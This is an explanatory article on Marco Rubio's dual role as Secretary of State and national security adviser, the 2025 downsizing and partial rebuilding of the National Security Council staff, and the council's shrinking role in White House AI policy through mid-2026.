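# Marco Rubio as National Security Adviser and the Downsizing of the National Security Council Staff

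## What the National Security Council staff does and how Rubio came to lead it

Marco Rubio, a Republican and former senator from Florida, became US Secretary of State in January 2025. On 1 May 2025 President Donald Trump also made him acting national security adviser, the head of the National Security Council (NSC) staff, and formally appointed him to the post in September 2026. Only Henry Kissinger, in the 1970s, had held both posts at once. The Secretary of State conducts the country's diplomacy and runs the State Department. The national security adviser works inside the White House and helps the president choose between the State Department's preferences and those of the Pentagon, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies. Within weeks of Rubio's acting appointment, the White House cut the NSC staff sharply.

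### The council and its staff

The National Security Council (NSC) is formally a committee made up of the president, a handful of cabinet members and anyone else the president invites. The press usually uses "NSC" to mean the White House staff who prepare the committee's decisions and follow up on them, and this staff is what shrank in 2025.

Congress created the council in the National Security Act of 1947, before which presidents had relied on ad hoc arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*, the council was meant to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy and help the armed services and civilian departments work together. Under the current statute, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the council advises the president, who makes the decisions. Its members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy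 and the treasury, and the director of the White House pandemic office. The president may add other members and invite officials such as the Director of National Intelligence or the National Cyber Director to attend meetings.

That section of the law does not mention the national security adviser. It says that a civilian executive secretary, appointed by the president, heads the staff. The adviser's authority comes from the president, who can fill the post without a Senate vote and replace the adviser through a social media post, as Trump did.

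The adviser has two conflicting jobs, which are to tell the president what the adviser thinks and to make sure the president hears the departments' views presented fairly, including those the adviser believes are wrong. Washington calls someone who does the second job well an "honest broker". The term owes much of its force to the Iran-contra affair of the 1980s, in which members of the NSC staff secretly ran arms sales to Iran and passed profits to rebels in Nicaragua. In 1987 the Tower Commission, appointed by President Reagan to investigate, recommended that the adviser act as an honest broker, that the NSC have its own legal adviser and that its staff stay out of operations. Reagan accepted all the recommendations, as Curlee (2026) recounts in *The Purge*, and Brent Scowcroft, adviser to the first President Bush, then built the committees that later administrations inherited.

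Julia Curlee is a party to the dispute. She was acting senior director for intelligence programs on the NSC staff at the end of President Biden's term and in the first days of Trump's second. The White House removed her on 2 April 2025, and her article attacks what the administration did to the staff. Its description of the NSC's committee system is less contentious than its verdict. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the committees' purpose in much the same way, saying that they let officials work through disagreements at lower levels and give every department with a stake a hearing.

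### One decision, four levels

Suppose an American company wants to sell a powerful AI chip to a Chinese cloud provider. The sale falls under export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell certain technology abroad. The Commerce Department issues these licences and settles most applications with a few other agencies. But this sale would set a precedent for many others, and the departments disagree about it, so the White House takes it up.

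A proposed chip sale to China goes first to a policy coordination committee, which some administrations have called an interagency policy committee. An NSC senior director chairs it, and officials of roughly assistant-secretary rank attend. Commerce might argue that the sale keeps Chinese buyers tied to American technology, and the Pentagon might answer that the Chinese army could rent the same computers. Intelligence analysts estimate how likely that is, and the State Department reports whether allies that make chip machinery would loosen their own rules in response. Much of the interagency work happens in this committee. It then sends more senior officials a paper with a few workable options (refuse, approve, approve a weaker chip) and each department's position on them.

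The paper next goes to the Deputies Committee, where the deputy national security adviser chairs a meeting of the departments' second-ranking officials. They examine it and can send it back with questions, such as what a buyer could still do with the weaker chip. Anything they cannot settle goes to the Principals Committee, which is made up of cabinet secretaries and chaired by the national security adviser. The secretaries either agree on a recommendation or explain their disagreement clearly enough for the president to judge it. The president chairs the full council, hears the argument and decides. Commerce then grants or refuses the licence, and the NSC staff check that the departments carry out the president's decision.

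Trump set out the structure of the council and its committees on his first day back in office, in the *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025). One change from President Biden's arrangements, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025), was that Trump merged the NSC with the Homeland Security Council, its counterpart for threats at home, on certain agreed topics. Under the memorandum, the national security adviser settles those topics with the homeland security adviser, who is thus a partner or a rival inside the White House.

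### Who works there, and how many

The NSC staff works in directorates, each led by a senior director and covering a region or a subject such as China, the Middle East, intelligence or technology. The senior people tend to be political appointees. Most of the rest are detailees, career officials on loan from the CIA, the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and other agencies, usually for one or two years. The NSC borrows them because it has very little money to hire its own people, according to the Daily Signal article *Inside Trump's Shake-Up of the National Security Council*.

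Borrowing staff from other agencies saves money and also brings in expertise and contacts. A detailee from the Treasury, for example, knows how to write a sanctions order that will survive in court and whom to call at the department about it. Curlee estimates that an NSC director needs 12 to 18 months on the job to acquire the necessary working knowledge. Detailees stay for one to two years, so some leave about when they have become good at the work, and even a settled staff always includes people who are still learning.

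A president who distrusts the civil service also has a political problem, because he did not choose most of the people who prepare his decisions. Former NSC employees told The Daily Signal that presidents find it hard to hire loyal staff there. In Trump's first term, career officials and military officers made disclosures that led to his impeachment over Ukraine. According to Curlee, that episode strengthened the belief among Trump and his political aides that detailees were potential adversaries.

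The size of the staff has gone up and down for decades. These are Curlee's figures for policy staff, which leave out support workers:

| President | Policy staff |
|---|---|
| Clinton | about 100, double the previous number |
| George W. Bush | about 204 |
| Obama | 222 at the peak |
| Trump, first term | about 119, after cuts that began in late 2019 |
| Biden | 186 at the end of the term |

Two of Obama's former defense secretaries, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, accused his National Security Council staff of micromanaging the agencies and contacting military commanders directly. In December 2016 Congress capped the professional staff at 200, effective 18 months later. The cap covers detailees and contractors but not support or administrative staff, which is one reason published totals differ so much. Axios, in *Scoop* (2025), put the staff at about 350 in May 2025, which fits under the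 cap only if that total includes support staff.

That section of the law requires an executive secretary and one employee to coordinate the response to foreign influence campaigns, but otherwise sets no minimum number of professional staff. The members of Congress who wrote the cap were worried about the staff being too big.

Headcount is a poor guide to how well the process works, though. George W. Bush had about 204 policy staff, but Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld often bypassed them. Curlee, who wants a staff of 100 to 200 again, partly blames this for the failure to plan for postwar Iraq. In Curlee's judgement, the 119 policy staff in Trump's first term still coordinated policy, with career officials in every directorate.

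### From Waltz to Rubio

Mike Waltz, a former congressman from Florida, was Trump's national security adviser in January 2025. In March he set up a group chat on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app, where senior officials discussed a coming strike on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. He mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to the chat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the launch times of warplanes there. Waltz took "full responsibility" for creating the group, and the White House insisted that nobody had shared classified information in it, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names Secretary of State Rubio as acting national security adviser*, carried by MPR News.

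The Signal chat was probably not the only reason for Waltz's removal. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with access to Trump, had been telling him to purge aides she considered disloyal. In early April, a day after she met him, the White House dismissed several NSC officials, including David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security. The Miami Herald gave more weight to concerns about Waltz's organisational and operational skills than to the damage from Signal. Liptak and Zeleny, in *With another role in his portfolio, Rubio ascends in Trump's orbit*, reported for CNN that Trump no longer trusted Waltz and that much of the West Wing had lost confidence in him. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say which mattered most to Trump.

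On 1 May 2025, news outlets reported that Waltz and his deputy, Alex Wong, were leaving. Trump then announced online that he would nominate Waltz as ambassador to the United Nations and that Rubio would serve as adviser "in the interim" while staying at the State Department. Wong's departure took longer than the first reports suggested. According to a CNN story on KION's website, he was staying for the time being to help with the handover.

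Rubio's own department seems to have had little warning. Its spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, found out when a journalist at her briefing asked about Trump's post minutes after it appeared, Lee and Amiri (2025) reported in *Secretary of State Rubio now has double role*. By then Rubio was also acting head of the foreign aid agency USAID and acting national archivist. Both of those appointments later expired, Axios noted in *"Rubio Realizing" memes become a White House gift* (2026).

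Rubio's interim appointment lasted more than sixteen months. Trump told NBC News on 4 May 2025 that Rubio was "not going to keep it long term", but he also said, in remarks reprinted by Mahoning Matters, "There's a theory that you don't need two people." That September, an NPR report on WYSU (2025) found no apparent urgency to name anyone else. In May 2026, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald still described Rubio as "acting".

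On 22 September 2026 Fox News Digital reported that Trump had "recently signed a commission" making Rubio national security adviser. It cited a senior State Department official, a White House official and a senior administration official, according to the extract in WCBM's *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (2026). The Hill reported the same news that day, citing White House officials, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *鲁比奥，正式添新职* (2026). *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (Martinez, 2026) notes that the White House gave no date for the signature, so the appointment may predate the 22 September reports. The commission changed Rubio's title more than his work, as Fox expected him to "continue to manage the National Security Council process", which he had been doing since May 2025.

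### One person in both posts

The case for the arrangement starts with Trump's confidence in Rubio. An adviser the president no longer trusts is of little use, however fair the process, and Waltz was close to that position by the end. "When I have a problem, I call up Marco," Trump told a Rose Garden audience on the day of the change. A White House insider quoted in Axios' *How Rubio became Trump's minister of many hats* (2025) made the same point, saying that the two men talk about sport. Dan Gelber, a Democrat who served with Rubio in the Florida legislature, thought he was perhaps the most reliable member of the cabinet.

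Defenders also like the short line of command. Advisers and secretaries of state have often been rivals (Kissinger, as adviser, eclipsed Secretary of State William Rogers for years), and having one person in both jobs removes that rivalry. Administration officials told Axios in May 2025 that the cabinet secretaries knew and liked each other and understood that their job was to carry out the president's will. The officials gave the example of Syria, saying that after Trump called for an end to sanctions, Rubio, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told their deputies to carry out the decision. One official called this a "complete reverse workflow", in contrast to sending papers up through the committees.

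The Syria example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how the departments carried out a decision that Trump had already announced. The committees exist mainly for the stage before a decision, when somebody has to find out what the options are and what might go wrong with each. Departments can carry out a president's decision quickly whether it followed a good process or no process at all.

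The most obvious objection is that one person lacks the time for both jobs. Thomas Wright, who served on Biden's NSC staff, told Lee and Amiri that the adviser's post alone is "more than a full-time job". He had watched Jake Sullivan, Biden's adviser, and Sullivan's deputy work 14 to 15 hours a day, six or seven days a week. A Secretary of State also has to travel, and State Department officials expected Rubio to keep doing so and to delegate at least some of the NSC management. A professor quoted in the Washington Examiner's *From 'Little Marco' to trusted right hand* doubted that one person could maintain oversight and accountability across so many duties, and added that much might depend on how long the arrangement lasted.

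The deeper problem is conflict of interest, which longer hours would not fix. In the chip sale example, the State Department might favor approval, perhaps because refusal would wreck a coming summit, while the Pentagon opposes it. The chairman of the Principals Committee is supposed to present both views fairly to the president. If he is also the Secretary of State, his own department is one side of the dispute. The department could send its deputy secretary to speak for it, but that deputy works for the chairman. Rubio may well be scrupulous about this, but the Pentagon would still have reason to take its argument to Trump outside the committee, and the more often departments do that, the less useful the committee becomes.

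President Nixon made Kissinger national security adviser in 1969 and Secretary of State in September 1973. He held both posts until November 1975, when President Ford made Kissinger's deputy, Scowcroft, national security adviser. Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice later each held the two posts at different times, as The Hill pointed out. Trump has cited Kissinger as proof that one person can do both jobs, but historians who spoke to the McClatchy newspapers saw Kissinger's experience as something of a cautionary tale.

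Kissinger is only a loose precedent for Rubio. Kissinger had run the NSC staff for more than four years before he also became Secretary of State, whereas Rubio had been Secretary for a little over 100 days when he inherited a staff that Waltz had assembled. Kissinger also held both jobs before the Tower Commission set out the honest-broker standard and Scowcroft built the present committees, so his record is weak evidence of whether a Secretary of State can chair those committees fairly.

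Much therefore depends on the people under Rubio. A deputy with time and standing can run many of the meetings, and well-staffed directorates can write the papers that a busy adviser has no time to commission. Three weeks after Rubio took charge of the staff, the White House began cutting it by roughly half.

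## The staff cuts of 2025 and the partial rebuilding

The White House removed people from the NSC staff in January, April and May 2025. Waltz was national security adviser for the first two rounds, and Rubio was in charge only for the last. Waltz had planned the January removals, but Trump decided on the April firings at an outsider's urging.

### January and April, under Waltz

Waltz announced the first round of cuts before he took office, telling Breitbart News that the detailees were "all going to go back" to their agencies, according to WHYY's *Trump team questioning civil servants at National Security Council*. On 22 January, the administration's third day, Waltz's chief of staff, Brian McCormack, spoke to about 160 of them on a two-minute phone call. He told them to stay reachable and to come in only if the NSC's leaders contacted them, according to Fortune's *Trump staff sends 160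 national security aides home* (2025). Some lost their White House email soon afterwards. Curlee, who was working there that day, describes the call as an order to clear their desks. The difference hardly mattered, because the administration eventually dismissed almost everyone left over from Biden's staff, as Reuters later reported.

New presidents always change the NSC staff, but usually more slowly. Trump kept about 50 Obama officials in 2017, by Curlee's account, and most of his own career staff stayed on for weeks or months under Biden in 2021. She says that after the January call other departments could not find anyone to talk to at the White House. Trump's appointees could not see highly restricted intelligence for days, and in some cases weeks, because the officers who would have arranged their access had gone home. An anonymous source in NOTUS's *Trump Is Operating With a Diminished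 National Security Council* similarly said that foreign embassies and US agencies "had no idea who to contact".

The April round, which followed Loomer's visit to the Oval Office on 2 April, was much smaller. Nakashima and Taylor reported in *White House Dismisses Scores of National Security Council Staff* that the White House fired at least five senior NSC aides. Curlee and Feith were among them. Curlee also lists the senior director for the Middle East, but she may have the date wrong, since Phillips (2025), in *Trump's drastic NSC cuts spark debate*, reported that Eric Trager, who held that job, left in May. Several of the people fired in April were conservative Republicans appointed by Trump's own team, so clearing out Biden's staff cannot explain their removal.

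### The cut of 23 May

Rubio's cut took a few weeks to prepare. He and Sergio Gor, the White House personnel director, went over spreadsheets of NSC jobs, salaries and overlapping duties, according to NBC News' *Marco Rubio working on major changes to National Security Council*. Gor's office re-interviewed staff members and asked some how big the NSC should be.

On Friday 23 May, before a holiday weekend, Rubio called the senior directors to a meeting at 3:45 p.m. About 35 minutes later, McCormack sent those who were leaving an email titled "Your return to home agency", which gave them half an hour to clear their desks. *More than 100 National Security Council staffers put on administrative leave*, by Atwood, Maher and Marquardt for CNN, reported that the White House put more than 100 people on leave that afternoon, both career officials and political appointees. One official called the timing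 "as unprofessional and reckless as could possibly be". The detailees still had jobs at their own agencies, and the White House promised to find other posts for the political appointees.

The cuts were uneven. Bowman and Ordoñez (2025) reported for NPR, in *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*, that the Middle East section went from ten people to five. The senior director for Asia kept his job but lost his whole team, including its China specialists. A month later the Western Hemisphere directorate, which used to have 12 to 14 people, had only a senior director. Curlee adds that the White House merged the post of NSC legal adviser, which the Tower Commission had recommended, into the White House Counsel's Office. The counterterrorism directorate and the homeland security adviser's office grew over the same period.

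People kept leaving after May. In July Reuters reported that McCormack had left and that the NSC had abolished some sections and merged others, such as those for the Middle East and Africa. The maritime office, a showpiece of Trump's plan to revive American shipbuilding, had lost five of its seven staff by early July. A White House official said the State Department and the White House budget office were now putting more emphasis on the subject.

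### How many people were left

A Reuters report in the Taipei Times put the size of the staff before the May cut much lower than Axios did, and other outlets gave other figures.

| Source | Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | May 2025 | About 350, to fall by about half | All staff, probably with support workers |
| NBC News | May 2025 | 300 in January, then about 150, with 50 to 60 as a possible target | "Staffers", with no breakdown |
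| Reuters, in the Taipei Times | May 2025 | Well under half of Biden's 300-plus before the cut, about 50 expected after it | Total headcount |
| NPR (Bowman and Ordoñez) | 24 May 2025 | About the size at the end of Trump's first term | Unclear, but O'Brien put the policy staff at that time at about 110 |
| NOTUS | Around late June 2025 | Fewer than 50 | Policy experts |
| Curlee | July 2026, about June 2025 | Fewer than 50 | Policy experts |

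The NBC and Reuters figures fit together. A staff of 300 that loses 160 detailees has about 140 people left, and losing a further hundred or so leaves about 40. (This ignores everyone Waltz hired in between, so the fit is partly luck.)

Axios' and Curlee's figures for the size of the NSC after the cut could both be right if the difference is support staff. Biden's NSC had 186 policy staff and more than 300 people in all, which implies well over a hundred support staff. Half of Axios' 350 is 175, which could include fewer than 50 policy experts if most of the support staff stayed. However, NOTUS reported that many junior staff had also gone, so support staff may not explain the whole difference.

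Reports disagree about the size of the staff just before the cut. Axios put it at 350 and Reuters at fewer than 150. Leaving out support staff could explain Reuters' lower figure, but Reuters compared it with more than 300 under Biden, which suggests that it counted them. NPR's figure is also hard to interpret. If its source meant policy staff, about 110 stayed, more than twice as many as NOTUS and Curlee report. Later departures could explain part of that difference, but probably not 60 people in a month.

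The best-supported figure for the summer of 2025 is fewer than 50 policy experts, although Curlee may have taken her number from NOTUS. By that figure, the policy staff shrank by nearly three-quarters from 186 under Biden, more than the "half" in the first reports.

### The argument over a small staff

One White House official justified the cuts to Axios by calling the NSC "the ultimate Deep State", Trump's term for career officials who work against an elected president. Trump's distrust of career staff owed much to the Ukraine impeachment. Rubio's was older. In 2017, as a senator, he told Trump that the Cuba policy Trump wanted was "never going to come from career staff".

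The officials also disliked the committees, which they said slowed decisions down. One of them said the "bottom-to-the-top approach" was going away. They wanted the president to decide first and the staff to make sure departments carried out the decision. They cited Syria as an example, saying that even the Justice Department, which had classed Syria's leader as a terrorist, went along once Trump had decided.

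Robert O'Brien, the last national security adviser of Trump's first term, and Alexander Gray, his chief of staff at the NSC, proposed a policy staff of 60 in *Now is the time to get the National Security Council right*. They gave the same figure for President Eisenhower's policy staff. The article appeared in the Washington Times eight days before the cut, and an official who lost his job told NPR that it was one of the catalysts. O'Brien and Gray argued that the departments should originate policy, while the NSC coordinates it and checks that the president's decisions take effect. They also wanted loyalty to be a condition of hiring because, they wrote, Trump had "suffered far too many rogue operators" (text posted online by their consulting firm, American Global Strategies, 2025). O'Brien also wanted a much larger budget so that the White House could hire its own staff instead of borrowing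 them.

Gans (2020), in *Enacting Trump's Revenge Campaign*, wrote that even a divided Washington agreed the NSC had grown far too large. But Gans objected to the cuts O'Brien was making at the time, because the choice of targets suggested a wish for purity more than for better government. The May 2025 cut raises the same doubt, because it fell mostly on people this White House had brought in. Nearly all the "holdovers" from earlier administrations that O'Brien had complained about were already gone.

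Some of the best criticism came from conservatives who accepted the administration's aims. Former NSC staff told The Daily Signal they worried that sending work back to the departments would give it to more career officials, the people the administration saw as the problem. The Daily Signal noted that 93% of political donations from State Department employees in 2019–20 had gone to Democrats. Victoria Coates, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, agreed that the staff should carry out the president's orders rather than prepare options for him. But she told Phillips that a very small staff cannot make large departments obey. In the first term, she said, the NSC had needed "a fair amount of heft" to get Iran's Revolutionary Guard designated as a terrorist organisation. The Syria example offers little evidence of how a small staff would handle reluctant cabinet secretaries,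 because they were willing in that case.

Critics from Democratic administrations worried more that the president would lose expert advice. Jonathan Finer, Biden's deputy national security adviser, told the Washington Post that the White House was throwing away "an enormous national asset", non-political experts on every subject that might turn into a crisis. Finer had helped to run the larger staff and could be expected to defend it. Philip Gordon, who advised Vice President Kamala Harris, made a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. He argued that a small NSC can work if the president leaves more to the departments, but that Trump needs more staff because he wants to run everything himself.

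Curlee makes the fullest case for a bigger staff, but her claim that the NSC had not had so few policy experts since Eisenhower is doubtful. NBC put the whole staff at 40 in 1991, NOTUS put it at 50 under the first President Bush, and Curlee herself writes that Clinton doubled the policy staff to about 100. Brent Scowcroft, whose committee system she wants to restore, therefore built it with about as many people as Rubio had after the cuts. American foreign policy covers more than it did in 1991, but 50 people can evidently run the committees if the president wants them to meet.

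Curlee says that in the first weeks of the administration, the new senior directors for China, Russia and the Middle East tried to restart the regular interagency meetings. By her account, the White House chief of staff suspended the meetings, and nobody could resume them without the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. The stoppage may have been less complete than she says, because the officials who spoke to Axios in May talked as if the committees were still obstructing them. If she is right, the expert-level process stopped under Waltz, months before Rubio cut the staff, and rehiring alone would not restore it.

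### Iran as a test

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, about a month after the cut. Trump's new senior director for the Middle East, Wayne Wall, had been in the job for 12 days at most and had half his predecessor's staff. Asked whether Wall had been consulted, a White House official told NOTUS that he had sat in on many of the cabinet-level discussions. The White House cited the ceasefire that followed as proof that the team worked. But the strikes were a poor test of the NSC staff, because they were a single operation that the Pentagon had been preparing for months, and the fighting ended soon afterwards.

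The war that began on 28 February 2026 was a harder test, and much of Curlee's argument depends on it. By then she had been out of the White House for almost eleven months. She later resigned from the CIA after 20 years as an analyst, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Her account of the war draws on published reporting, not firsthand observation.

Curlee argues that the United States and Israel went to war without clear plans for a long conflict or for what Iran might do to shipping. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, and global energy prices jumped. The Trump administration had barely consulted its European allies, and the major ones refused when Trump asked them for ships to reopen the strait. Curlee quotes a senior US official who told CNN that "without a real interagency process led by the NSC, the planning falls apart". Gregory Treverton,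 a former NSC staff member, also thought the administration had misjudged Iran's response. Three weeks into the war, he wrote in *How the National Security Council typically functions* that Trump seemed to have sidelined the intelligence agencies.

The strait is weaker evidence against the staff cuts than it first appears, because a warning about it reached Trump without the NSC's help. Curlee reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told him before the strikes that Iran might close it. A working committee might have pressed the departments on their next steps, such as escorts, oil reserves and private talks with allies, but it could not have made Trump give the warning more weight.

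The evacuation is stronger evidence. Roughly half a million Americans were living in the Middle East, and the State Department did not urge them to leave until two days after the bombing started, when airspace across the region had closed. Callers to its emergency line heard a recording telling them not to rely on the government for help in getting out. Matching the Pentagon's timetable to the State Department's plans for civilians, with charter flights ready, is ordinary interagency work. Rubio ran both the State Department and the NSC staff at the time, so rivalry between the two cannot explain the delay. Secrecy might, since telling half a million people to leave would have warned Iran. Curlee does not discuss that possibility.

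Curlee sees the same pattern in Venezuela. The CIA and special forces spent months planning the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, and they succeeded in January 2026, while the NSC's Western Hemisphere directorate had almost no working staff. More than four months later, Maduro's vice president was still in place, and she could find no settled American plan for the country. In both cases the military part went largely as intended and the trouble came in work that no single department was responsible for, as one would expect if coordination had broken down.

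None of this shows that a larger staff would have prevented the failures. Trump could have bypassed a staff of 186, just as Cheney and Rumsfeld bypassed George W. Bush's staff before the Iraq war. Curlee's figure of fewer than 50 is for June 2025, and she gives no number for February 2026, eight months after the White House started hiring again.

### Hiring again, and the 2026 reshuffle

Hiring began within weeks of the cut. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reported that the White House was adding NSC staff at Rubio's direction. The Asia directorate gained staff first, and its senior director got back at least three people the administration had removed. A White House official told NOTUS that the NSC had been refilling posts steadily since the cuts and that the Western Hemisphere directorate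 was next. Curlee's description of that directorate before the Venezuela operation suggests that it added few staff.

In 2026 the changes reached the top of the staff. Rubio's two deputies at the NSC were Andy Baker, who was also Vice President JD Vance's national security adviser, and Robert Gabriel, who was close to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Gabriel left in late May, and Mike Needham took his place. According to the Latin Times, Needham used to run Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group, and had worked for Rubio most of the time since 2018, first as his Senate chief of staff and then as counselor and head of policy planning at the State Department.

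The heads of the Europe and Latin America directorates both left in June. The Europe chief, Charles McLaughlin, was on loan from a Pentagon-funded university, and the White House said his term was up. One candidate to replace him was another Rubio aide from the State Department. According to Reuters' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, most of the staff had been shut out of key decisions since Rubio took over. Some of Reuters' sources thought the moves would give Rubio tighter day-to-day control, and the report raised the possibility that the NSC would regain some of its old influence.

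Baker's departure followed in August. He had stayed months longer than planned to hand over to Needham and to Cliff Sims, Vance's new adviser, and was joining O'Brien's consulting firm, according to Jewish Insider's *Andy Baker, one of JD Vance's closest foreign policy advisors, is leaving* (2026). With Baker and Gabriel gone, Rubio no longer had a deputy whose main tie was to Vance or Wiles. Needham's ties are to Rubio and the State Department, and Jewish Insider still described him as the department's counselor in August. If he kept that post, the official who would normally chair the Deputies Committee also worked for one of the departments that argue their positions there.

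The NSC could become more influential without growing. The 2026 reports on these moves name the people who came and went but give no headcount, so it is unclear whether the staff has grown much since the summer of 2025. Slattery (2026) wrote in *White House national security official Andy Baker to depart administration* that the broader significance of the turnover was unclear, because Trump and his cabinet secretaries have often handled the biggest foreign policy problems themselves and left little even to their most senior staff.

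## AI policy in the White House after the cuts

Seven weeks before the May 2025 cut, the White House fired the head of the NSC's directorate for technology and national security, where AI policy would naturally sit. David Feith, a China expert who had worked at the State Department and the Pentagon, had run the directorate for less than eleven weeks, according to Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer* (2025). Waltz, his boss, sat in on Loomer's meeting with Trump, but the Presidential Personnel Office carried out the firings, Fortune (2025) reported.

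The NSC used to be central to technology issues that cut across departments, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. An official like Feith would normally have handled a dispute such as the one in spring 2026 over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should test powerful AI models. It is unclear who has run the directorate since Feith, or whether it survived the mergers of summer 2025 as a separate section.

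The NSC's cyber office could also claim a role in AI policy. Its senior director, Alexei Bulazel, was responsible for policy on cyber threats and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role*.

### Rubio and the AI Action Plan

On paper, the national security adviser had a leading part in AI policy at the start of Trump's second term. On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered the adviser, the president's science adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto to write an AI action plan within 180 days, according to the text in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, had the AI and crypto job. The order also let Kratsios and the national security adviser decide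 which other departments should take part.

Waltz was the adviser when Trump signed that order. Rubio inherited the task with twelve weeks left and signed the plan as national security adviser, along with Kratsios and Sacks, when it came out in July 2025. OSTP led the drafting and oversees the plan's implementation.

Rubio's signature is therefore poor evidence that the NSC staff shaped the plan, because the order required whoever was national security adviser to help produce it. Feith's firing and the May cut fell within the 180 days, so the NSC was losing most of its policy experts while OSTP was writing. Rubio did have a stake in the plan as secretary of state. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes international AI diplomacy as one of the plan's three pillars, and much of that work belongs to the State Department.

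### The response to Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS. Attackers with such a model could break into banks, power companies or government networks faster than anyone could repair the flaws.

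Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to act. He and Vice President Vance had questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about security before the release, and on the day of the announcement he called in the heads of the largest banks, Horizon reports. The Pentagon had recently blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its model be used for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Bessent also lobbied the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who took his worries about the financial system seriously and helped reopen communication with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

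Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had the better formal claim to lead. Congress created his office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government, and the office reportedly drafted much of an executive order on Mythos and similar models. Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), citing anonymous officials, reported that the two men disagreed over who was responsible for what. Cairncross believed that the Treasury had become too involved, and by June their dispute had worsened.

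Other officials contradicted each other in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council (the White House office for economic policy), said the White House was studying a process for AI models similar to the one for approving new drugs. Wiles and Sacks played this down, and Hassett then said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, published new testing agreements with AI companies and had to take the web page down days later. A source told Axios that staff received no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*). The underlying dispute was over whether Commerce or the national security agencies should test the models.

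Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives in attendance, but the White House postponed it hours beforehand. Sacks, who had left his White House post to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, had reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating and that the order might slow American progress against China. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew of the postponement in advance.

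Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The draft would have let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR. The revision also added the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to the officials whom the drafters of the testing scheme had to consult.

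Lutnick's role soon became much bigger. Later in June he imposed export controls on Anthropic that restricted foreign access to a model itself. Earlier controls on AI had mostly covered chips and the machines that make them. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime, which the order signed days earlier expressly did not create.

The NSC staff took part in the response, but their exact role is unclear. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House effort "includes the West Wing and the National Security Council", but did not describe the NSC's work. Horizon concluded from reporting on the order that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting it. Axios' June account of who was running AI policy covered Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, but did not mention Rubio or any of his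 NSC staff. Reporters could have missed a good deal, because NSC staff do much of their work in closed meetings and some of this work was classified. But if the NSC had been settling the dispute between Bessent and Cairncross, at least one of the many officials who complained about the dispute would probably have said so.

### What the presidential documents assign

The documents Trump signed support the same conclusion. Three days after the order, he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The table compares the tasks in both documents with those in the January 2025 order.

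| Document | Tasks for the national security adviser | Main tasks for others |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 23 January 2025 | Write the AI Action Plan with the science adviser and the AI and crypto adviser; help choose which departments take part | The economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director and the chosen departments help with the plan |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Give views on cyber defence directives for civilian agencies | Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws; Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA design the testing scheme; the NSA director decides which models it covers |
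| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Receive reports on contract waivers; give views on a reserve of outside AI experts; review a joint strategy on AI risk | The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA write the risk strategy; the science adviser and the budget director plan computing facilities; the Secretary of State writes a strategy for working with allies |

In seventeen months the adviser's role shrank from co-writing the president's AI plan to commenting on other people's work. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the June order, mentions the adviser once, in the passage on civilian agencies. The section on powerful new models omits the adviser but includes the chief of staff, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. The order gives the NSC a small role, so Horizon exaggerates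 slightly in saying it has none.

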